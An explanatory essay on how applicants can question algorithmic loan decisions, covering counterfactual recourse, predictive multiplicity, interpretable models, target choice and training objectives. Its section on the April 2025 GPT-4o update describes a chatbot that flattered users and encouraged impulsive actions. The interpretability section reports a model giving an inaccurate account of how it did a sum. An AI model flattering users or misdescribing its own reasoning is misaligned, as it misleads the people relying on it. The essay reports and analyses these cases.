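Advice on how to get a different decision next time is called recourse. Barocas and colleagues identify several hidden assumptions in it, the first being that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Their example concerns income and length of employment. Suppose Mara's lender also added 0.01 for each year in her current job. She has been there for four years, and her estimate is still 0.80. She learns that another 5 thousand of income would be enough and finds a new job that pays it. Her estimate rises by 0.10 for the income but falls by 0.04 for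 the lost years, to 0.86, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed two more years and got a raise of only 4 thousand, she would have reached 0.90. The original advice assumed that her other features would stay the same, but changing jobs also reset her length of employment.

The second assumption is that training data can show which changes are comparable. The median-based distance treats two changes as equal if they are equally large relative to the variation among the lender's applicants, which has little to do with how hard either change would be for Mara. People also have aims that the lender knows nothing about. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would be unwise to stay in their current one just to get a better prediction from a credit model.

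Advice also assumes the model will behave predictably. Lenders routinely retrain credit models, so Mara could pay off 2 thousand and find that the formula has changed. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must keep even if its model changes. Steady progress may not improve an applicant's chances either. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours applicants with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots the target ends up worse off.

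### Who picks the explanation

Many changes would reverse a typical refusal, so someone has to choose which to mention. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), a mathematical study, divides counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be numerous. In the everyday sense of those words, no particular change is necessary for Mara, because she can leave either her income or her debts as they are, and many different changes would be sufficient.

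Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives decision-makers a new kind of power. A lender can choose between true answers, giving the one that helps the applicant most or the one that earns the lender the most money. Mara's lender could tell her to pay off debt or to earn more. It could also offer her the loan at the higher interest rate, which earns it 3 thousand if she repays and for which her 0.80 chance of repaying is enough. If the higher rate didn't change that chance, the lender would expect to make 0.80 × 3 − 0.20 × 9 = 0.6 thousand on the loan. At the ordinary rate, it would expect to make nothing on an applicant with exactly a 0.90 chance. The lender therefore has a reason to mention the more expensive loan and not mention that she could pay off the 2 thousand of debt.

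This kind of selection is hard to spot from a single explanation, because nothing in the explanation is false. Mara could ask for several, and whether the lender had fixed its distance measure and comparison group before it saw her application. Some researchers propose giving applicants a varied set of counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist, because enough answers reveal the model. Three answers are enough to reveal a formula as simple as the lender's.

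### Do the explanations help people?

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand decisions, contest them and get better ones in future. Recent experiments give only partial support for the first hope. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no explanation, feature importance scores, counterfactuals that name a single value, or counterfactuals that give a range. Only participants given ranges understood the model significantly better than those given no explanation. The experiment did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found from single values.

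One possible reason is that people read too much into a single value. If Mara hears that an income of 35 thousand would have been enough, she will assume that 36 thousand would be too, and with her lender's formula she is right. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that such readings can be false when a model's decision boundary is complicated, and proposes attaching a card to tell the user which readings are valid for that model. A range provides some of this information, because it covers the values between its endpoints.

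*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a 2025 study of people making loan decisions with AI assistance, had more discouraging results. Participants who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the AI's information less well than those who saw it without any explanation (p = 0.039). They also reported understanding the explanations less well than participants who saw feature-based ones (p = 0.015). However, the participants were in a loan officer's position rather than Mara's, and these results reflect how well they felt they understood, which may differ from how well they actually did. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation and found that how well they worked depended heavily on the setting and the user, which may be why earlier findings were inconsistent.

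There is less evidence about recourse. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) says that researchers have rarely tested their methods on real users. It studied how 41 people, given realistic credit scenarios over two days, chose between suggested changes. It proposes that people weight the features and judge a suggestion by whether it is acceptable to them as well as by how close it is to their current situation. This fits the objection that distance in the training data is a poor guide to what an applicant would be willing to do.

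Whether explanations help people contest decisions is still largely a matter of argument. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* analyses counterfactuals, LIME and a related method, and concludes that all three are of limited value for contesting decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites an objection by Taylor (2024) that explanations can miss the factors that made the difference. Mara's counterfactuals support the sceptics, since she can't object to a refusal merely because debts of 10 thousand would have reversed it.

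A counterfactual can give someone grounds to contest a decision when it changes a feature that should not matter. In the law school example, the smallest changes that would have given the two Black students an average prediction included changing their race to white as well as raising their test scores. This is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, although it doesn't by itself prove unlawful discrimination. A system designed to give only practical advice would leave race out, because nobody can act on it. Barocas and colleagues warn that such advice could even persuade people that they had been refused for something within their control. So an applicant who wants to contest a decision should also ask which features outside her control would have changed the result if they had been different.

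## Questioning the choice of model

Counterfactual explanations, LIME and SHAP all take the lender's formula as given. Mara can also question the formula itself, by asking how it works or why the lender used it instead of another model. How it works is easy to explain in her case, because the formula is one line of arithmetic, but very hard to explain for a large neural network. Why the lender chose it can be hard to answer for either kind of model, since a model that anyone can follow may still be a poor choice.

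Comparing predictions doesn't always show which model is better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for everyone in the data. Gender influenced one of them, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A woman would have had grounds to complain about only the first model, even though both would have given her the same result.

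### An equally accurate model that approves Mara

Suppose an analyst at the lender fits a decision tree to the same loan records, and the tree and the formula do equally well on the test records. The tree first separates applicants who owe more than 15 thousand from the rest, then divides the rest by whether they earn at least 25 thousand. Mara owes 12 thousand and earns 30 thousand, so she falls in the group with smaller debts and larger incomes, where 92% of past borrowers repaid. Her estimate is therefore 0.92, and she gets the loan because the cut-off is still 0.90.

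The estimates of 0.80 and 0.92 can both be correct, because each can describe a different group that Mara belongs to. Perhaps 80% of past borrowers with a formula estimate of 0.80 repaid, and 92% of those in the tree's group did. The lender could object that the tree's group is too broad, because it includes people with hardly any debt, who raise its repayment rate.

The lender can check this against past borrowers whose income and debts were close to Mara's. If there were 400 of them and 320 repaid, the formula is the better guide. If there were 20 and 17 repaid, the repayment rate is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.08, which is compatible with both estimates. In that case the lender has no good reason from its records to prefer either model, yet the lender's choice between them determines whether Mara gets a loan.

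### Counting the people affected by the choice

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of about equally accurate models that disagree about particular people. The term comes from Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, who also proposed ways to measure it for yes-or-no predictions. Start with the most accurate model of some kind, h₀, and call its error rate R(h₀). Choose a small margin ε, such as one percentage point, and collect every model h of that kind for which

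R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε.

Researchers often call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Marx and colleagues compute two figures from it:

- Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one other model in the set.
- Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer replaced h₀ with a single other model from the set.

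Their smallest example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features. The outcome is positive for the 50 people who have exactly one of the features. No linear rule can get everyone right, but four linear rules each get 75 people right, and each is wrong about a different 25. Any two of these rules disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. No one gets the same prediction from all four rules, so the ambiguity is 100%.

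Accuracy limits the discrepancy, because when two models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about someone, exactly one of them is wrong. The disagreements therefore can't outnumber the two models' errors added together. The best model's error rate is R(h₀) and a competing model's is at most R(h₀) + ε, so the discrepancy is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. If the best model is wrong about 1% of people and the margin ε is one percentage point, replacing it with a competing model can change at most 3% of predictions.

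Marx and colleagues measured both figures on eight datasets about reoffending in the United States. For each person, a solver looked for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction. If that model's error was within the margin, the person counted towards the ambiguity. With a margin of one percentage point, the ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the datasets. On 5,380 records of people scored by COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts use, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy was 17%. In a related dataset on violent crime, the choice of model affected the predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

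These figures come from a hard prediction problem. The best linear model for the 5,380 records made wrong predictions for a third of the people, so models could give different predictions for many people. Ambiguity also counts a person if just one model's prediction differs, however many match.

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose a figure for each person that takes this into account. Their method works for any kind of model:

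1. Find the most accurate model.
2. Train a few hundred alternatives, each on a random resample of the training data and with different settings and random seeds.
3. Keep those whose accuracy is within the chosen margin.
4. For each person, work out what share of the kept models are in the minority.

They call the result the conflict ratio, which ranges from 0 to 0.5. If 12 of 200 models would approve Mara, her conflict ratio is 0.06, and the lender can reasonably say that nearly every good model refuses her. If 90 would approve her, the ratio is 0.45, and the models give little reason to refuse her rather than approve her.

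A few hundred models can be enough to find most of the disagreement. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for an exhaustive list of over 2 million. But a narrow search can miss most of it. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44% when they tried 1,100 models that differed only in how strongly the fitting penalised large parameters. So a conflict ratio above zero proves that good models disagree about someone, but a ratio of zero may only mean that the search was too narrow. The margin also matters, because the ten percentage points that Frohnapfel and colleagues allowed in two of their experiments would let in models that a lender could fairly reject as worse.

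Comparing models by their yes-or-no predictions can also hide disagreement between them. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that make the same yes-or-no predictions but estimate one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. The difference would matter to a borrower whose interest rate depended on the estimate.

Agreement among models doesn't show that they are right. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, notes that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it is correct. If every alternative model was trained on loans made in a recession, all of them might underestimate Mara's chance of repaying.

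### Two recent tests in real institutions

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found less disagreement than the earlier work might suggest. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether someone will reoffend and return to prison after release. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 alternative models, all within a margin of one percentage point. Each model adds up whole-number points for features of a person's record.

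The models gave quite different points to the same features, but two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people released in 2019, and most disagreements were about people close to the threshold. This is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the 44% for COMPAS, because Singh and Castillo kept only models with small differences in error rates between groups and didn't search person by person for a model that would reverse the prediction. They acknowledge that such a search might find more disagreement.

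*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether disagreement between models changes what people decide. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each of 19,545 applications, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models, one on one year of past applications and the other on two. A random draw determined which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants.

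Among those applicants, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.21). There could still be a real effect, because the margin of error allows a rise of about one point, which would be large when only about 4% of these applicants got in. But the officers clearly weren't just following the score, since they also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university didn't use any score as a threshold. Mara's lender applies its cut-off automatically, so the choice of model can decide whether she gets the loan without anyone reading her file.

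### How to choose among equally accurate models

When several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them by another criterion, such as how evenly errors fall across groups. A company can't say that accuracy forced it to use a model with unequal effects if an equally accurate model affects groups more equally. As Frohnapfel and colleagues note, some researchers have therefore argued that firms should search for less discriminatory models.

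In one such search, Singh and Castillo defined groups by age, sex and nationality, and looked for models that minimised the largest gap in error rates between any two groups. On the 2019 releases, the search brought this gap down to 5 percentage points. However, models fitted without the search already had average gaps of only 2.5 points in false alarms and 5.9 points in missed reoffenders on those releases, so the search may not have added much. A fairness criterion may also leave more than one model to choose from. When Marx and colleagues used such a criterion to break the tie on the COMPAS data, 102 models remained.

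Another option is to give people the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. This policy wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who didn't reoffend, down from 43.0% with models fitted for accuracy alone, but it missed 31.1% of those who did, up from 17.0%. They defend it with the legal principle that doubts should favour the defendant, and they argue for it only in punitive decisions.

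That argument is weaker for a loan. If the formula and the tree are equally credible, a sensible estimate for Mara is halfway between them, 0.86. The lender would then expect to lose 0.4 thousand by lending to her (0.86 × 1 − 0.14 × 9). To expect a profit, it would have to be more than five-sixths sure that the tree was right. So Mara is entitled to ask why the lender prefers the formula when an equally accurate model approves her, but that model's approval doesn't by itself give her a right to the loan.

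### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A lender could also prefer models that people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, whose form is simple or constrained enough for people to follow. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if the company that owns it keeps it secret.

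Her first argument is against the usual alternative of keeping the black box and adding a separate explanation. She says such an explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, one could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader can't tell which. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs may rely on different features. Criminal record and age are correlated with race in US data, so a rule based on race could imitate a model that uses them but not race.

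She also has practical objections to complicated models. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If each entry independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. And a judge who knows something that isn't on the form can't tell how far to adjust the score, because its calculation is secret.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She reports that a model with three rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Her team could interpret the results and so correct the data, which improved predictions more than switching algorithms did.

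The Catalan study provides more recent support. The point-based models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on reoffenders and on everyone else) of 70.0% on the 2019 releases. Boosted trees, a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended, reached 70.7%. All this evidence comes from structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and conviction counts. Rudin accepts that deep neural networks have a large advantage on images, though she thinks developers can make some aspects of them interpretable without losing accuracy. Her argument is therefore much stronger against an opaque model for ordinary loan applications than against one that analyses medical scans.

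Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reject the trade-off for a different reason, arguing that complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. If a result follows from one law, and you replace that law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly imply it, the result still follows and you still have an explanation, though it is harder to understand. They may be right about the word "explanation", but an applicant needs an explanation she can understand, so Rudin's practical point still holds.

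Erasmus and colleagues also mention philosophers who see no special problem with opaque models, because human decision-makers are opaque too. This is a reasonable defence of using an opaque model instead of a loan officer, but it doesn't help a lender that could have used an interpretable model of equal accuracy.

Rudin recognises that a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, which may be a simpler reason why such models are rare. An applicant facing a black box can therefore ask whether the lender tried to build an interpretable model, and how much accuracy it would have lost by using one.

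Mara's lender already meets Rudin's standard, because its formula is interpretable. The tree that would approve her is also interpretable. Mara can therefore see exactly how the two models differ, but interpretability gives the lender no reason to choose one over the other.

### When an arbitrary choice wrongs someone

Suppose the lender admits that it could just as well have used the tree. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) says that a borrower in this position may have grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman are more cautious in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that an arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the person it affects unless there are special circumstances. A criminal sentence is plausibly one such case, since a court owes a defendant good reasons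 for punishing her. But if one lender among many refuses Mara for a poor reason, she can go to another.

Creel and Hellman think this changes when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data. The same arbitrary feature of a model can then exclude someone from a range of opportunities.

Suppose Mara applies to ten lenders, and half of all equally good models would approve her. If each lender picks its model independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is 1 in 1,024. If all ten buy the same model, the chance is 1 in 2. On average, five lenders refuse her in both cases, but with a shared model she gets either ten offers or none. A shared model can therefore do serious harm even if no single lender has treated her badly.

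Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere. This would make the decisions less acceptable to the public, since Singh and Castillo report that people often dislike randomisation. Randomness also makes sense only for people on whom good models disagree. If nearly every good model refuses an applicant because she is very unlikely to repay, her refusals have a common reason, and randomness would only hide it. So Mara should ask the lender how many others use its model, and what her conflict ratio is.

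### Looking inside a large neural network

Suppose the lender uses a large language model, and Mara asks how it works. A list of its parameters wouldn't help her. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find parts of a network's calculation that people can recognise, then test whether those parts affect the output.

A prominent example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. Single units in such models tend to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to re-express the model's internal activity using about 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. They used these features to build a substitute for parts of the model, then traced which features influenced which others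 on a given prompt.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The trace showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", though there was also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. To test the trace, the researchers went back to the original model and replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the step through Texas affected the answer, because a merely plausible explanation would not have predicted the change.

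The method explains only one prompt at a time, and the researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute also leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and it doesn't account for how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. A lender might use such a trace to test whether Mara's debts affected one refusal, but the trace wouldn't show how the model treats applicants in general.

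Asking the model how it reached an answer isn't a reliable way to find out. When the researchers traced how it added 36 and 59, they found that one route approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

### What theorems about networks can explain

Mathematicians have also proved expressivity theorems, which are general results about what neural networks can represent. According to an early one, networks built from sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as you like.

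With a single input, such as debt x, it is easy to see why. Let s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a large number k, the expression

s(k(x − 5)) − s(k(x − 10))

is close to 1 when x is between 5 and 10, and close to 0 elsewhere, apart from narrow strips near 5 and 10. This gives a block over one stretch of debts. Multiply each block by the height you want, put many narrow blocks side by side, and you can follow any continuous curve.

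Räz says such theorems explain how a network could compute a function, not how an actual network does. One reason is that the parameters in the proofs are constructed, whereas developers find parameters by training, which isn't guaranteed to reach the same ones. The networks in the proofs can also be unrealistically large. With ten blocks per input, covering income and debt takes 100 patches, but covering twenty inputs takes 10²⁰. In early theorems for networks with few layers, the number of parameters needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs, though later results are less extreme.

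The theorem covers both a function that gives Mara 0.80 and one that gives her 0.92, so it can't explain why a particular network gives her either number.

Results about what a model can't represent are more useful because they apply to every model of that form, however the developer trained it. For example, a linear formula has only one weight for debt, so an applicant who thinks small debts should count for less per thousand has to question the lender's choice of a linear formula.

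## Questioning what the training optimised

Mara can accept that the lender uses a linear formula and still ask why it has these parameters. The weight of 0.05 on debt comes from a procedure that minimised a particular measure of error in predicting a particular recorded outcome. The cut-off of 0.90 depends on what the lender thinks each kind of mistake costs. People chose the error measure, the outcome and the cut-off, and there should be a record of each choice.

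| Choice | What to ask | Who usually made it | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | Which recorded outcome does the system predict, and how do you define it? | Managers and data scientists, or the company that sold the system | The documentation of the data, or the sales contract |
| The measure of error | What did the training make as small as possible, and did every record count equally? | Data scientists, sometimes by keeping the software's default | The training code |
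| The costs of mistakes | What do you gain on a repaid loan and lose on a default? | Managers in credit or finance | The lending policy and the accounts of past loans |
| The training procedure | How many versions did you train, and how did you pick this one? | Data scientists, with some details left to chance | The settings and logs of the training runs |

These records help only if someone kept them. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) write that auditors generally need logs to trace what contributed to a decision, and they count creating and storing those logs among the costs of explanation. They think a high-stakes lawsuit can justify disclosing source code and training data, but in other situations they think the code may explain little. Mara doesn't need the code for most of these questions, because the lender could answer each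 in a sentence or two.

### The target

The lender had to define "repaid". Suppose it counts a loan as repaid only if the borrower never missed a payment, and that half of the borrowers like Mara who miss one still pay everything back. Her 0.80 is then her chance of never missing a payment. Her chance of paying everything back is 0.80 plus half of the remaining 0.20, or 0.90, which is high enough for a loan. Every record in this example is correct, but the lender is still predicting the wrong thing. Recorded outcomes can also contain errors.

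The best-known real case comes from US health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that helps health systems choose patients for extra care, such as support from dedicated nurses. The program gives each patient a risk score, and at the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment, while doctors considered those above the 55th. The hospital treated the score as a measure of health needs, but the developers had trained the program to predict medical costs.

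The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. They checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above that percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

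The scores predicted cost fairly well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't prevent the bias, which came from the target. A patient who asked only how the program weighed her details could have received an accurate answer without learning about the bias.

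To test the effect of the target directly, the researchers trained three new programs in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients in the top 3% of each program's scores:

| Target | Black share of this group | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
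| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the program to predict health conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. It also made the program better at finding ill patients and worse at finding expensive ones, so the right target depends on which patients the hospital wants to find.

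The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the target to a combination of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Few studies of deployed systems have such direct evidence about which part caused the bias.

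Doctors' review of the scores corrected little of the bias in this study, which matters because a decision-maker might defend the scores by saying that people review them. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have made the group 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have made it 26.9% Black.

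### When the goal itself is objectionable

The usual lesson from this case is that the developers chose a poor stand-in for health. A textbook chapter, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, points out that the health system may have mainly wanted to save money. In that case, cost was a good target for the system's goal, but patients could reasonably reject that goal.

Obermeyer and colleagues say that reducing costs was at least part of the programme's goal. They also cite evidence that such programmes don't reduce costs overall, which makes total cost a questionable target even for someone who wants to save money. The manufacturer's willingness to try another target suggests that it wasn't committed to predicting costs alone. This is weaker evidence about the health systems and insurers that bought the software, which may have had different aims.

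Mara can test which kind of problem she has by asking the lender to state its goal, then asking whether it would switch to a target that fits that goal better. If the lender says it wants to know who will repay in full, it has a reason to stop counting a single missed payment as a default. It might still refuse because the records needed for the better target don't exist or cost too much to collect, so a refusal doesn't prove it has a hidden aim.

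But suppose the lender earns most from borrowers who pay late and run up fees, so it trains a system to predict its profit on each customer. Mara might get the loan because the system predicts that she will struggle to repay it. A more accurate system would make her position worse, and the data scientists couldn't fix the problem by finding a better target, because this one already fits the lender's goal exactly. Her complaint is about how the lender makes money, so she should take it to the lender's managers or a regulator.

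### The measure of error

Once the lender has a target, it needs a way to measure how wrong a prediction is. Suppose it has records of 100 borrowers with details like Mara's, of whom 80 repaid, and the model gives all of them the same estimate, q. Count repayment as 1 and default as 0. If the training minimises squared error, it looks for the q that makes

80 × (1 − q)² + 20 × q²

as small as possible, which is 0.80. If it minimises the plain size of the errors, the total is 80 × (1 − q) + 20 × q, or 80 − 60q. This gets smaller all the way up to q = 1. The lender would then predict that Mara is certain to repay, and approve her.

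Here the lender has a good reason to choose squared error. If it approved all 100 borrowers, it would gain 80 thousand on those who repaid and lose 180 thousand on those who defaulted. Squared error gives an estimate that matches the repayment rate, which the lender needs to compare with its cut-off.

Counting every record equally is harder to defend when borrowers differ in ways the model leaves out. Suppose each thousand of debt lowers the chance of repayment by 0.06 for employees and by 0.02 for self-employed people. Employees make up three quarters of the lender's borrowers, and debts vary equally in both groups. If the other two parameters stay the same and the formula has one weight for everyone, training will give the average over all borrowers, 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.05. If the measure of error gave the two groups equal importance, the weight would be 0.04 and Mara's estimate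 would be 0.92.

That would be an improvement if Mara is self-employed, because 0.04 is closer than 0.05 to the right weight for her. If she is an employee, 0.04 is further from the right weight, and the lender would be approving a loan it should expect to lose money on. The lender could avoid this trade-off by adding employment status to the formula.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 the AI company OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and attributed the behaviour to what it had rewarded in training.

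Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. The score, or reward, plays the same role as the measure of error in Mara's formula, except that higher is better. Developers usually combine several reward signals, and the weight on each can determine which behaviour the model learns.

The weight given to users' approval can determine whether training favours candour or flattery. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the candid reply gets a combined score of 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering reply gets 0.6 + 0.3w. The candid reply scores higher when w is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering reply, even though neither the replies nor users' approval of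 them has changed.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar shift. An update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

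This explanation is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the facts, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, a test like the one Obermeyer and colleagues ran when they changed only the target. It also mentions that users' saved memories made the problem worse in some cases, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

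The company's own checks had missed the problem partly because they had similar gaps. Tests on a small number of users showed that people liked the new model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it launched the update. It later admitted that its release notes hadn't said enough about the changes. Users could see that the chatbot had started flattering them, but they couldn't find out about the new reward signal until OpenAI described it.

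### The costs of mistakes

The lender could refuse Mara when she would have repaid, missing a gain of G, or lend to her when she would default, losing L. If it has no better use for the money, its cut-off for the probability of repayment should be L/(G + L), which is 0.90 when L is nine times G and 0.75 when L is three times G. Mara's estimated probability is 0.80, so the lender should approve her if L is no more than four times G (0.80/0.20 = 4).

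Mara can also work out the costs that a cut-off implies. For a cut-off t, the ratio L/G is t/(1 − t), which is 9 for a cut-off of 0.90. She can then ask for the accounts behind that figure. Suppose the loan is for 10 thousand, and the lender set L at 9 because it assumed it would recover only 1 thousand after a default. If its accounts show that it usually recovers 6 thousand, L is 4 and the cut-off falls to 0.80. Mara would then qualify without any change to the formula or to her details.

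The calculation includes only the lender's costs. A wrongful refusal also harms Mara, who might have to go without a car she needs for work. If someone valued that harm at 2 thousand and added it to the cost of refusing her, the threshold would fall to 9/(1 + 2 + 9) = 0.75. But a loan she can't repay would harm her too, and counting that would raise the threshold. A private lender may not have to count either harm, but a public agency would find it harder to explain why it counted only its own costs.

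We can also ask where the system accounts for costs, because a lender can accidentally count them twice. Some developers include costs in training, for instance by counting each default nine times in the measure of error. For the 100 borrowers like Mara, squared error would then be smallest at q = 80/(80 + 9 × 20), or about 0.31. This number is no longer a chance of repayment, and the matching cut-off is 0.50. If the lender still used the 0.90 cut-off, an applicant would need about a 99% chance of repaying to get a loan. Someone has to read the training code and the lending policy together to find the mistake, because neither would look wrong on its own.

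### The training procedure and its random elements

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A computer works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. In symbols, a parameter θ becomes

θ − η × (slope of the error at θ),

where η sets the size of the step. For the 100 borrowers like Mara, the slope of the average squared error is 2q − 1.6. Starting from q = 0.50 with η = 0.25, the estimate moves to 0.65, then 0.725, and each further step halves its distance from 0.80.

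Some of this procedure depends on random choices, which the computer generates from a number the developers set, called the random seed. As *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains, the seed can affect the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. It doesn't change the final estimate in the calculation above, but it matters when the records allow more than one good solution.

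Suppose a lender's formula also includes years in the current job and years at the current address, and the two numbers are equal in every old record. The records then determine the sum of the two weights, say 0.04, but not how to divide it between them. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 0.02 and 0.02, while weights that start at 0.01 and −0.01 end at 0.03 and 0.01. Both versions fit every record equally well, but an applicant who has been in her job for five years and moved house last week gets 0.10 from the first and 0.15 from the second.

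D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Predictive multiplicity concerns the people such predictors disagree about, whereas D'Amour and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the predictors behave in conditions that the usual test doesn't cover. They trained groups of models that differed only in their random seeds. Some of their results were:

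- Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.
- Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in accuracy on images from a type of camera that was absent from their training than on the standard test.
- A hundred versions of a language model called BERT rated how similar two sentences were, and the correlation of their ratings with people's was between 0.87 and 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between those associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

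The gender result matters most for someone questioning a decision, because a developer looking only at the ordinary test would have had no reason to prefer one version to another. The same paper found signs that the accuracy of ten skin-condition models varied across seeds for one skin type, but called that analysis exploratory.

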